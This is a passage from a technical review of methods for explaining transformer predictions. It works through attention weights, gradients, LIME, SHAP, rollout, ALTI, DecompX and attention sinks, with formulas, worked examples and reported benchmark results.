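The mixing problem should carry over fully to transformers and may well be worse there, because a BiLSTM mixes the words once before its attention layer, while a transformer mixes them again in every layer. The limits of saliency also apply to transformers. Ding and Koehn measured some of them in one, and a score based on a single deletion misses joint effects in any network. It is less clear whether Feng and colleagues' results carry over. Their models made confident predictions on fragments because nothing in training had discouraged it, and a model trained on far more varied text might respond to the single word "did" quite differently.

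## What can be proved about scoring each word

Experiments on small classifiers don't show whether a larger or better-trained model would behave differently. A proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, which a large language model may or may not do. The most detailed results apply to models with one attention layer, and the most general result applies to almost any neural network.

### Three explanations of a one-layer model

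In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau derive what attention, gradients and LIME each compute for a sentiment classifier with a single attention layer. LIME is a method that removes random sets of words from a text, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses each word's coefficient as its score. The classifier has several heads, but one is enough to see the result. A special token supplies the query, word $t$ gets the attention weight $\alpha_t$, and the output is

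$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the number that the output layer computes from the word's value vector. It is positive for a word that favours a positive review and negative for one that counts against it.

An attention heat map shows $\alpha_t$ and leaves out $u_t$. It therefore has no sign, and it can give a high score to a word with $u_t = 0$, which adds nothing to the sum. The gradient includes both quantities:

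$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{u_t - f}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_k^\top q\right]$$

Here $e_t$ is the word's embedding, $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn it into a value and a key, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, $q$ is the query and $d$ is the dimension of the keys. The first term is the effect of changing what the head copies from the word. The other is the effect of changing how much attention the word gets, and more attention raises the output only if $u_t$ is above the current average, $f$. Gradient times input then comes to the following, with $s_t$ as the attention score:

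$$A_t = \alpha_t\left[u_t + s_t\,(u_t - f)\right]$$

Suppose a word has $u_t = 0$, an attention weight of 0.4 and an attention score of 2, and the output is 1. The heat map gives the word 0.4, and gradient times input gives it −0.8. If the word is deleted and the other words take over its attention in proportion, the output rises to 1.67, so its leave-one-out score is −0.67. The output rises because the word contributes nothing of its own but takes attention away from words that do. Gradient times input gets the direction of this effect right and its size roughly right, while the attention weight indicates neither.

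As in Jain and Wallace's averaging models, $\alpha_t$ is a factor of the gradient score, so the two tend to correlate. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models. Gradient times input also has a weakness, because $s_t$ appears by itself in the formula. If all word embeddings shared a component that raised every $s_t$ equally, the predictions would stay the same but the gradient-times-input scores would change.

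For LIME, the derivation gives an approximation:

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha'_t u'_t\right)$$

The primed quantities belong to the placeholder that LIME substitutes for the word. A word gets a score near zero if the placeholder would have contributed as much, so the score depends on the choice of placeholder. The approximation assumes a long text without repeated words, attention scores within fixed bounds, and an input window much longer than the text. In tests, it also worked well for reviews with repeated words.

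In one example review, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, unlike all the other methods. Every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights because they include the output layer. This is plainly right for this model, though scoring words by $\alpha_t u_t$ would fix most of the problem with attention with almost no extra computation. The proof shows that it is a mistake to read an attention weight as a word's contribution, because the weight is only one factor of that contribution.

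A deep model has no fixed $u_t$, since later layers transform what a head copies in ways that depend on the rest of the text. Lopardo and colleagues have no formula for that case, but they trained a classifier with six layers and six heads and compared LIME with the average attention in the first layer for one negative review. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. One review is not enough to show how the relation changes with depth.

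### Different weights, same head output

Even the factor $\alpha_t$ is uncertain, because different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if a head reads three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, equal weights produce an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Moving weight from the middle token to the outer two in equal parts never changes the output.

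Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such freedom exists in every head once the text is longer than the head's dimension. Put the value vectors, multiplied by the output matrix, into a matrix $T$ with one row per token. The head's output at one position is then $aT$, where $a$ is the row of attention weights. A change $\tilde a$ in the weights has no effect if

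$$\tilde a\,T = 0$$

With $n$ tokens and value vectors of dimension $d_v$, $T$ has rank at most $d_v$, so these changes form a space of at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 32 heads share 4,096 dimensions, so $d_v = 128$. At the 1,000th token of a prompt, at least 872 independent directions of change have no effect on the head's output or on anything the model computes from it.

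Attention weights must also sum to 1, which reduces the number of directions to 871. They cannot be negative either, but softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, there may be almost no room to move. Position also matters. Because of the mask, the 100th token draws on only 100 tokens, so the theorem does not guarantee any alternatives there.

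To remedy this, Brunner and colleagues subtract from the weights the part that lies in these directions and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have dimension 64, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts grow towards 128. It can also change the interpretation, since ordinary attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at the token that separates sentences and effective attention does not. But effective attention can be negative, and infinitely many other sets of numbers give the same output. Effective attention is the set with the smallest sum of squares, so calling it the part that "actually affects" the output overstates how special it is.

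Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in Brunner and colleagues' proof, which shows that other weights would give the same output but not that the head could compute them. A head gets its scores from queries and keys with $d_k$ numbers each, so the matrix of scores for a whole text has rank at most $d_k$, which rules out many sets of weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but still not unique in general.

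A rough count for 1,000 tokens and a dimension of 128 supports the same conclusion. The queries and keys contain 256,000 numbers, of which about 16,500 are redundant because different queries and keys can produce the same weights. Keeping the head's output fixed at every position imposes 128,000 conditions. That leaves more than 100,000 degrees of freedom, so other weights that give the same output should exist, even among those that queries and keys can produce. With queries and keys of only 50 numbers each, the conditions would outnumber the free numbers. This fits Bhardwaj and colleagues' proposal to shrink the keys. They also propose enlarging the value vectors to the full size of the embedding. They report that the more identifiable models performed as well as the standard one on ten text classification datasets.

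The count assumes that queries and keys can be chosen freely for each text. In a trained model, the same matrices compute them for every text, so the model computes exactly one set of attention weights for a given prompt. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights applies here too, and only training can show whether complete models with other attention weights exist. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) provides evidence from artificial languages of nested brackets. Transformers with the same design and training data learned visibly different attention patterns, most of which did not resemble the stack that a programmer would use to match brackets. As in the 2019 dispute, though, each pattern may accurately describe its own model.

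Under this theorem, attention weights still show which words a head attended to, but not that it had to attend to them to produce its output. On a long prompt, many other distributions of weights would have produced the same output. Showing that a word was necessary requires changing the word and checking how the output changes.

### Why the scores do not add up

If two words score 2 and 1, it is natural to expect that removing both will lower the output by 3. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, studied whether a transformer can behave this way. In an additive model, each token has a weight $w$, and the output is a constant plus the sum of the weights:

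$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

They proved that no one-layer transformer can match such a model on all texts, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word. With $b = 0$, an additive model gives $w$, $2w$ and $3w$ for one, two and three copies. In an attention head, identical tokens get identical scores, so each of $k$ copies has a weight of $1/k$. They also have the same value vector $v$, so the head's output is

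$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v = v$$

The rest of the network receives the same input however often the word occurs, so its output cannot change. Adding more heads does not help, because each one returns its own constant. The additive model still fails if it gives a token a different weight at each position in the text. The same argument applies to each layer of a deeper transformer, because the first layer turns identical vectors into identical vectors and passes them to the next.

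Leemann and colleagues leave out the position information that real models add to the embeddings, and they treat the special classification token in models such as BERT as an ordinary word. The second simplification matters because a special token can let the network recover the sum of the word weights. If a head attends equally to $n$ words and one special token, the special token's share of the attention is $1/(n+1)$, from which the network can compute the number of words. The head can pass on this share along with the average of the word weights, $\sum w/(n+1)$, and dividing the average by the share gives the sum. The feed-forward block would have to approximate this division, which is difficult to do precisely but not impossible.

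Leemann and colleagues argue that position information makes no practical difference, because the network would have to undo the softmax for an exponentially growing number of possible texts. The construction with the special token needs only two numbers, whatever the text, so their argument does not rule it out. Whether transformers learn anything like it depends on training, and there is better evidence on that question.

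Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT, and GPT-2, with 1 to 12 layers, on artificial reviews of up to 30 words. The log odds of a positive label, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a negative label, were exactly the sum of the word weights. "Perfect" had a weight of 1.5, so repeating it should give log odds of 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and so on. Simple fully connected networks roughly learned this pattern. The transformers, all with their usual position information, gave almost the same output however often the word appeared. SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, gave each "perfect" a score that was too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

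Additive models did better on ordinary texts from the same dataset than on texts made up of one repeated word, which are an extreme case. A linear model fitted to the transformers' outputs had a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the transformer. The true log odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6, so if the variance of the transformers' outputs is anywhere near that, an additive model leaves only a small part of it unexplained.

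### A value and an importance for each word

In place of one score per word, Leemann and colleagues propose two. Their model, SLALOM, gives each token a value $v$, which is the output for that token alone, and an importance $s$, which sets its share when other tokens are present:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

In one example, a four-layer BERT's output was 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". Its output for "worst perfect" was 0.0. An additive model that fits the other four outputs predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", even if it has separate weights for the first and second position. SLALOM with equal importance for both words predicts −0.05, the average of 2.5 and −2.6.

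The example also shows that adding up leave-one-out scores can misstate the effect of deleting several words. If the model averaged these values exactly, "perfect perfect worst" would get 0.8. Deleting either "perfect" would lower the output by 0.85, so the two scores add up to 1.7. But deleting both would lower the output by 3.4, to −2.6.

If a model follows SLALOM exactly, $2|V|-1$ runs recover all the scores for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. Running each token alone gives its value. Running a pair of tokens $a$ and $b$ with different values then gives the share of $a$ and, from it, the difference in importance:

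$$g = \frac{F(a,b)-F(b)}{F(a)-F(b)}, \qquad s(a)-s(b) = \log\frac{g}{1-g}$$

This calculation is numerically unstable, so in practice Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of model outputs. One version uses random pairs of words from the text, and the other uses copies of the text with up to five words deleted.

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it would lead to a positive prediction on its own but counted for little next to other words. A single score could not show both. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words from a text, the version fitted to deletions predicted the change with up to 70% lower squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the layers. This version had the advantage of being fitted to data that resembles the test, though LIME has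 the same advantage.

Its word rankings were no better. The table gives average results for BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 in a test that deletes the top-ranked words first. A higher number means the prediction falls faster.

| Method | Film reviews (IMDb) | Restaurant reviews (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, fitted to deletions | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM, fitted to word pairs | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
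| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.172 | 0.247 |

SLALOM does have an advantage in speed. With 5,000 samples, it took 2 to 4 seconds per text, compared with about 12 for SHAP.

SLALOM has a limit of its own. Because it always takes an average, no single set of scores can handle both "not good" and "not bad". For "not good" to be negative while "good" is positive, "not" must have a negative value. But then "not bad" averages two negative values and is also negative. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases. They also applied it to BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, but there they tested only plausibility, by comparing the scores with words that people had marked as important.

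Additivity also depends on whether removing a word changes the length of the text. If every text has the same length and a head attends equally to all tokens, the head's output is a sum of one term per token divided by a constant, which is exactly additive. The repeated-word proof works only because the length changes. The LIME formula of Lopardo and colleagues looks so simple because a placeholder keeps the length fixed and, in a long window, one replacement barely changes the attention weights on the other tokens. The result of Leemann and colleagues therefore counts against adding up scores to predict the effect of several deletions, but it does not rule out using the scores to rank words or to describe a single deletion.

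### What complete scores cannot reveal

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so its scores add up by design. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that completeness has a drawback when a method is also linear. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

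For example, suppose two models each take a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising beyond that input. The second model's output climbs to 1.1 at an input of 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 at an input of 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, since both outputs went from 0 to 1. Yet increasing the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

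To extend this to many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on only one of them. Linearity and completeness then fix that input's score as the output minus its average over the baseline. By bending the function away from the actual input, they can give the score any value they like without changing how the model behaves nearby. Every score is therefore compatible with every local behaviour. Suppose a user must decide from the scores which of two behaviours a model has, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the worst-case chances of being right when the model has one or the other. The theorem states that

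$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1$$

which someone can also achieve by flipping a coin.

The theorem needs inputs that can vary continuously, a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range in question, and a class of models rich enough to include the bent functions, such as ReLU networks of moderate size. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often the methods fail on models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the methods to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but no better on images. None of the experiments used text.

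How far the theorem applies to language models depends on whether words are replaced or deleted. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. That would cover replacing a word with any of thousands of others, but not deleting it, since the word is then either present or absent. The theorem therefore gives no direct reason to distrust SHAP about deletions, but it is a reason to distrust a heat map as a guide to rewording a prompt. In particular, a score of zero does not mean that the output is insensitive to the word.

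Sarpong and Commey summarise the result too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP and integrated gradients do meet the two requirements, but this reveals little about nearby inputs. A later theorem is closer to their description. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. The theorem is mainly a reason not to draw conclusions about the data from one model's ranking, and it matters less for explaining that model.

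The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to every question. If the model is linear, all the methods they tested recover its behaviour. For a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to it, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients may not. However, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of a function made of flat steps, whose gradient is accurate but contains no useful information about the function. It also describes explanations that are perfectly faithful because they restate the prediction.

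The most reliable alternative is to choose the question first and then run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough runs can answer such questions with any desired reliability, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the sensitive models without false alarms, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Checking whether deleting one particular word changes the output takes one extra run.

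## Measurements of attention in multi-layer transformers

From the second layer of a transformer onward, an attention weight applies to a position whose vector already contains information from other words. A heat map of a late layer can therefore highlight "good" when the head is using information about "not" that an earlier head copied to that position.

### How much of a word remains at its position

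Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, which has 12 layers. For each internal vector, they computed the gradient with respect to every input embedding, then divided the size of each gradient by the total for all inputs to get each input token's share. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so an equal split would give each token about 1.7%. The position's own token usually remained the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers some other token contributed more at 30% of positions.

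Brunner and colleagues could still recover most of the input words from the last layer. They trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input embeddings, and the closest match in the text was the right token 93% of the time. This is compatible with heavy mixing, because picking one token out of about 58 takes little information and the rest of the vector can hold information about other words. Neither result shows which part of the vector a later head copies, which a reader needs to know to interpret a heat map.

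The nearest neighbours contributed the most to the mixing at every depth, though distant words contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. An attention weight on a word in a late layer of BERT therefore often applies to that word together with its surroundings. In a model that generates text, the mask allows only earlier words to mix in.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both treat the network as a graph, with a node for each position in each layer and attention weights on the edges between layers. A position also keeps its own vector through the residual stream, so they average each layer's attention matrix, $\bar A_l$, with the identity matrix. The first method, attention rollout, then multiplies the matrices:

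$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 \bar A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1$$

Take two tokens and two layers, with a mask, so that the first token attends only to itself. The second token's attention weights are (0.8, 0.2) in layer 1 and (0.1, 0.9) in layer 2. Averaging with the identity turns them into (0.4, 0.6) and (0.05, 0.95). The second token's final vector can draw on the first token in two ways. It can read the first position in layer 2, or it can read its own position, which already holds information from the first token:

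$$0.05\times 1 + 0.95\times 0.4 = 0.43$$

Rollout therefore gives the first token 0.43, while the last layer on its own suggests 0.1.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from the final position to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the two paths to the first token carry 0.05 and 0.4, so its score is 0.45, and the second token gets 0.60. The scores don't sum to 1 because the algorithm computes each one separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout. When the length of a text doubles, rollout needs about four times as much computation and flow about sixteen times as much.

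Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the scores with input gradients and with the effect of replacing each word with a marker for an unknown word. The table gives mean rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

| Score | Replacement, layer 1 | Replacement, layer 6 | Gradient, layer 1 | Gradient, layer 6 |
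|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow predicted the effect of replacing a word much better than the attention weights did. But the first layer's plain weights did almost as well, at 0.69, so using them avoids most of the problem in this small model. Rollout and flow also improved little on attention weights in DistilBERT, a pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema tested for sentiment on 100 sentences. In its last layer, correlations with the gradient were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

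*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) raises two objections to these tests. One is that all the reference scores came from the model itself. This objection is weak if the aim is faithfulness, since scores independent of the model can only show whether an explanation is plausible. The other is that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, which does not show whether rollout is better than a gradient.

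Rollout also leaves out most of what a layer does. It omits the value vectors, so a head that copies almost nothing counts as much as one that copies a lot. It also omits the feed-forward layers. Its scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. Averaging the heads hides the differences between them. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, which later measurements contradicted.

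### Adding the size of what a head copies

A large weight on a short vector adds little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore multiplied the attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W_O$$

For ordinary words in BERT, the correction is moderate. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ is typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average. The correction matters far more for BERT's separator token, which gets a large share of the attention in many heads. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger the separator's weight was, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary words. Once its vector was multiplied by its weight, the separator contributed very little.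 Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that the attention weights did not reflect.

Kobayashi and colleagues then used both scores to align words in a German-to-English translation model, matching each English word to its highest-scoring German word. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with the corrected score. The corrected score also had a lower error rate than the gradient method of Ding and colleagues, which Bastings and Filippova had cited in favour of saliency. Two programs made for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Averaged over all layers, however, the error rate was 68.5% with attention weights and 60.4% with the corrected score, so most layers gave poor alignments either way. Agreement with human alignments is also closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

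### From single layers to the whole network

The correction describes one layer at a time. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) combined such scores across layers with rollout and replaced the equal split with the measured size of the residual stream. It also included both normalisation steps in each BERT layer, but left out the direct effect of the feed-forward part. The table shows how well each version agreed with a gradient-times-input score in BERT on sentiment (SST-2), inference between two sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

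| Layer scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal split | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured split | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, equal split | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured split | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

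Ordinary rollout, in the first row, had no useful relation to the gradient scores. Most of the improvement came from including the value vectors and the residual stream. In the fifth row, including one more component of the network made the scores useless until its counterpart was included too, so a partial account of a layer can be worse than a cruder one. The whole comparison also depends on the gradient being correct, which the experiments on small models gave good reason to doubt.

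*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures how much each token influences the output of a whole layer, including its feed-forward part. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and records how much the layer's output vectors change. Because each score covers only one layer, the method still needs rollout to combine the scores across layers and trace influence back to the input.

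Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to using length at all. Suppose three words add the vectors (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −2) to an output, which is then (3, 0). The second vector is the longest, but most of it cancels against the third. Their method, ALTI, scores a word by how close its vector $T_j$ comes to the total $y$, measured by summing the absolute differences in each coordinate:

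$$c_j \propto \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j\rVert_1\big)$$

In the example, the first word gets the entire score and the other two get nothing. This avoids giving credit to the vectors that cancel, but it is crude, because the second word supplied a third of the output.

ALTI also uses rollout to combine layers. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting the top-ranked words and measuring how far the predicted class's probability fell. On SST-2 with BERT, the average drop was 0.074 for ordinary rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc, 0.223 for integrated gradients and 0.317 for ALTI. ALTI's scores also varied less than gradient scores across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. Adding the second normalisation step made almost no difference to ALTI, although it had been essential to GlobEnc.

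Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, dropped rollout. Rollout reduces each word's influence to a single number per layer, which loses the direction of the vector. DecompX splits the vector at every position into one part per input word, $x_i = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$, and carries all the parts through the network. In an attention layer, the part that belongs to word $k$ becomes

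$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\; x_{j\leftarrow k}\,W_V^h W_O^h$$

with a share of the layer's constant terms added. The feed-forward layers are harder because they are not linear. For each unit, DecompX divides the actual output by the actual input and multiplies every word's part by this ratio, so the parts still add up to the right total. The classifier at the end gets the same treatment. Each word ends up with a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class sum to its logit.

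The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability when Modarressi and colleagues masked the top-ranked words in BERT's input. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
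| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX performed best throughout, and when Modarressi and colleagues removed its components one at a time, leaving out the classifier hurt performance most. ALTI outperformed integrated gradients except on the two tasks with pairs of texts. But the comparison disadvantaged the gradient methods. Integrated gradients ran with only about ten steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. Its scores were also vector lengths, which have no sign, so they could not separate words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Methods that separate them do better on this test.

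The decomposition is exact only in that its parts add up to the total. It takes the attention weights as given, so a word gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. The feed-forward rule can also miss a word's effect. Suppose one word adds 3 to the input of a ReLU unit and another adds −4. The input is −1, the output is 0, and both words get a score of zero for this unit, but deleting the second word would raise the output to 3. Saturation causes the same kind of failure for plain gradients.

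All these tests used BERT and similar models with a few hundred million parameters at most. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to evaluate even GPT-2. The sequence of methods shows that much of the poor performance of attention maps comes from what they leave out, but it doesn't show how well the repaired versions would do in a model with 80 layers.

### High weights on words that oppose the prediction

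*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tries to measure how much it matters that attention weights have no sign. The test removes or masks the input with the largest absolute score and checks whether the model's confidence in its prediction rises or falls. If the score is positive, confidence should fall. If it rises, the explanation has presented evidence against the prediction as a reason for it. In one restaurant review that a model classified as negative, raw attention gave positive weights to both "good service" and "horrible garbage".

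Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine explanation methods. The table gives the share of inputs that failed for raw attention and for three ways of combining it with the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight. Yelp contains reviews, AG News contains news articles, and VQA 2.0 contains questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
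| Weight times sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight times size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In about 30% of texts, the word with the most attention counted against the prediction. Correcting attention by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, did not help much, because a length is never negative and so cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Deletion metrics that remove many words at once did not reveal the problem, probably because the words ranked just below the top one mostly supported the prediction.

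Multiplying by the size of the gradient (third row of the table) adds no sign, but it reduced failures at least as much as adding the sign did, probably because it selects words with more influence. The test counts any change in the wrong direction, however small, and Serrano and Smith had found that removing the top word often changed very little. So some of raw attention's failures are probably cases where the top word hardly mattered, which is a different fault from getting the direction wrong.

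Almost all methods failed more often when Liu and colleagues added layers to their recurrent and convolutional models. The evidence for transformers is narrower, because they tested only two, both on questions about images. Raw attention failed in about 40% of cases in one of them. Weight times gradient also did worse in the transformers than in the simpler models, so even the best repair in this test loses some of its advantage with depth.

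### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention but contributes little content. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads in Llama and other widely used models. Periods and line breaks can also be sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the first two layers attend mainly to recent tokens, and the sink dominates in later layers.

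*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports attention measurements for GPT-2, a small model, on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average. An equal split would have given it between 2.5% and 4.8%.

The most common explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the head puts its weight on a token without copying anything from it. Kobayashi and colleagues' short separator vectors fit this explanation well, as does a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

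Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the attention sink at position 1 in GPT-2 to three parts of the network. The first feed-forward layer turns the signal for position 1 into a vector with a few extremely large entries. The key matrices pick up those entries, and a constant term in the queries matches the resulting keys, which raises the attention score of position 1 regardless of the text. Setting the constant term to zero reduced the sink from 56.3% to 25.1%. Giving the first token the second token's position signal reduced it to 1.7%. Erasing the first token's identity left it at 56.1%, so the sink in GPT-2 depends on the position and not on the word there.

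Many newer models have no such constant term but still have sinks, so the sinks must form in another way. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, where the first token's vector grows to hundreds of times its previous size in one early layer. The sink appears in the next layer. From then on, the first token's vector is almost the same for every input, so heads can attend to it as a fixed point, but it contains very little information about the text.

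### A proof that some tasks require a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary for at least one kind of task, so a better training procedure would not remove them. In this task, each text begins with a start token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, apart from the start token. At every other token, it must output zero.

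For a model with one softmax attention layer, the theorem concerns the weight $a_{i1}$ that position $i$ gives to the start token. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$a_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In other words, as the model gets better at the task, nearly all the attention at these positions has to go to the start token.

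The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives an ordinary token a noticeable weight at a position where the output should be zero. The vector it copies from this token must then be close to zero. The vectors of several tokens can't just cancel each other out, because the model must also output zero on shorter texts with fewer tokens. But the same value matrix is used at the trigger, where the output depends on the content of these tokens. If the matrix maps two different tokens to nearly zero, the model gives almost the same output for both, although the correct averages differ. At positions where the output should be zero, the attention must therefore go to the start token, whose content the task never requires.

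ReLU attention replaces the softmax with scores that can all be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer model of this kind that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start token, so the requirement that weights sum to 1 forces the sink. Small trained models also had strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

The result for deeper models is weaker. It guarantees a sink at one or more positions in at least one layer, and it covers stacks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks. Real models have sinks in almost every head, far more than the result requires. The theorem does show that no training method can remove every sink from an attention-only softmax model that performs the task well.

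### What a sink does to a heat map

On an attention map, a sink appears as a bright stripe down the column of the first token. If the first token takes 0.90 of the attention and two later words get 0.06 and 0.02, all the other columns look almost equally dark, even though one word gets three times as much attention as the other. Multiplying each weight by the length of the copied vector makes the sink fade without inflating the weights of an inactive head. This works better than deleting the sink's column and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, which makes a head that gives the sink 0.99 of its attention look just as active as one that gives it 0.20.

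Rollout makes the problem worse. Under a causal mask the first position attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it can never leave. Suppose every later position gives the first token half of its attention in each of 32 layers. After averaging with the identity, a quarter of the remaining share moves to the first token in every layer, and what is left for all the other tokens together is

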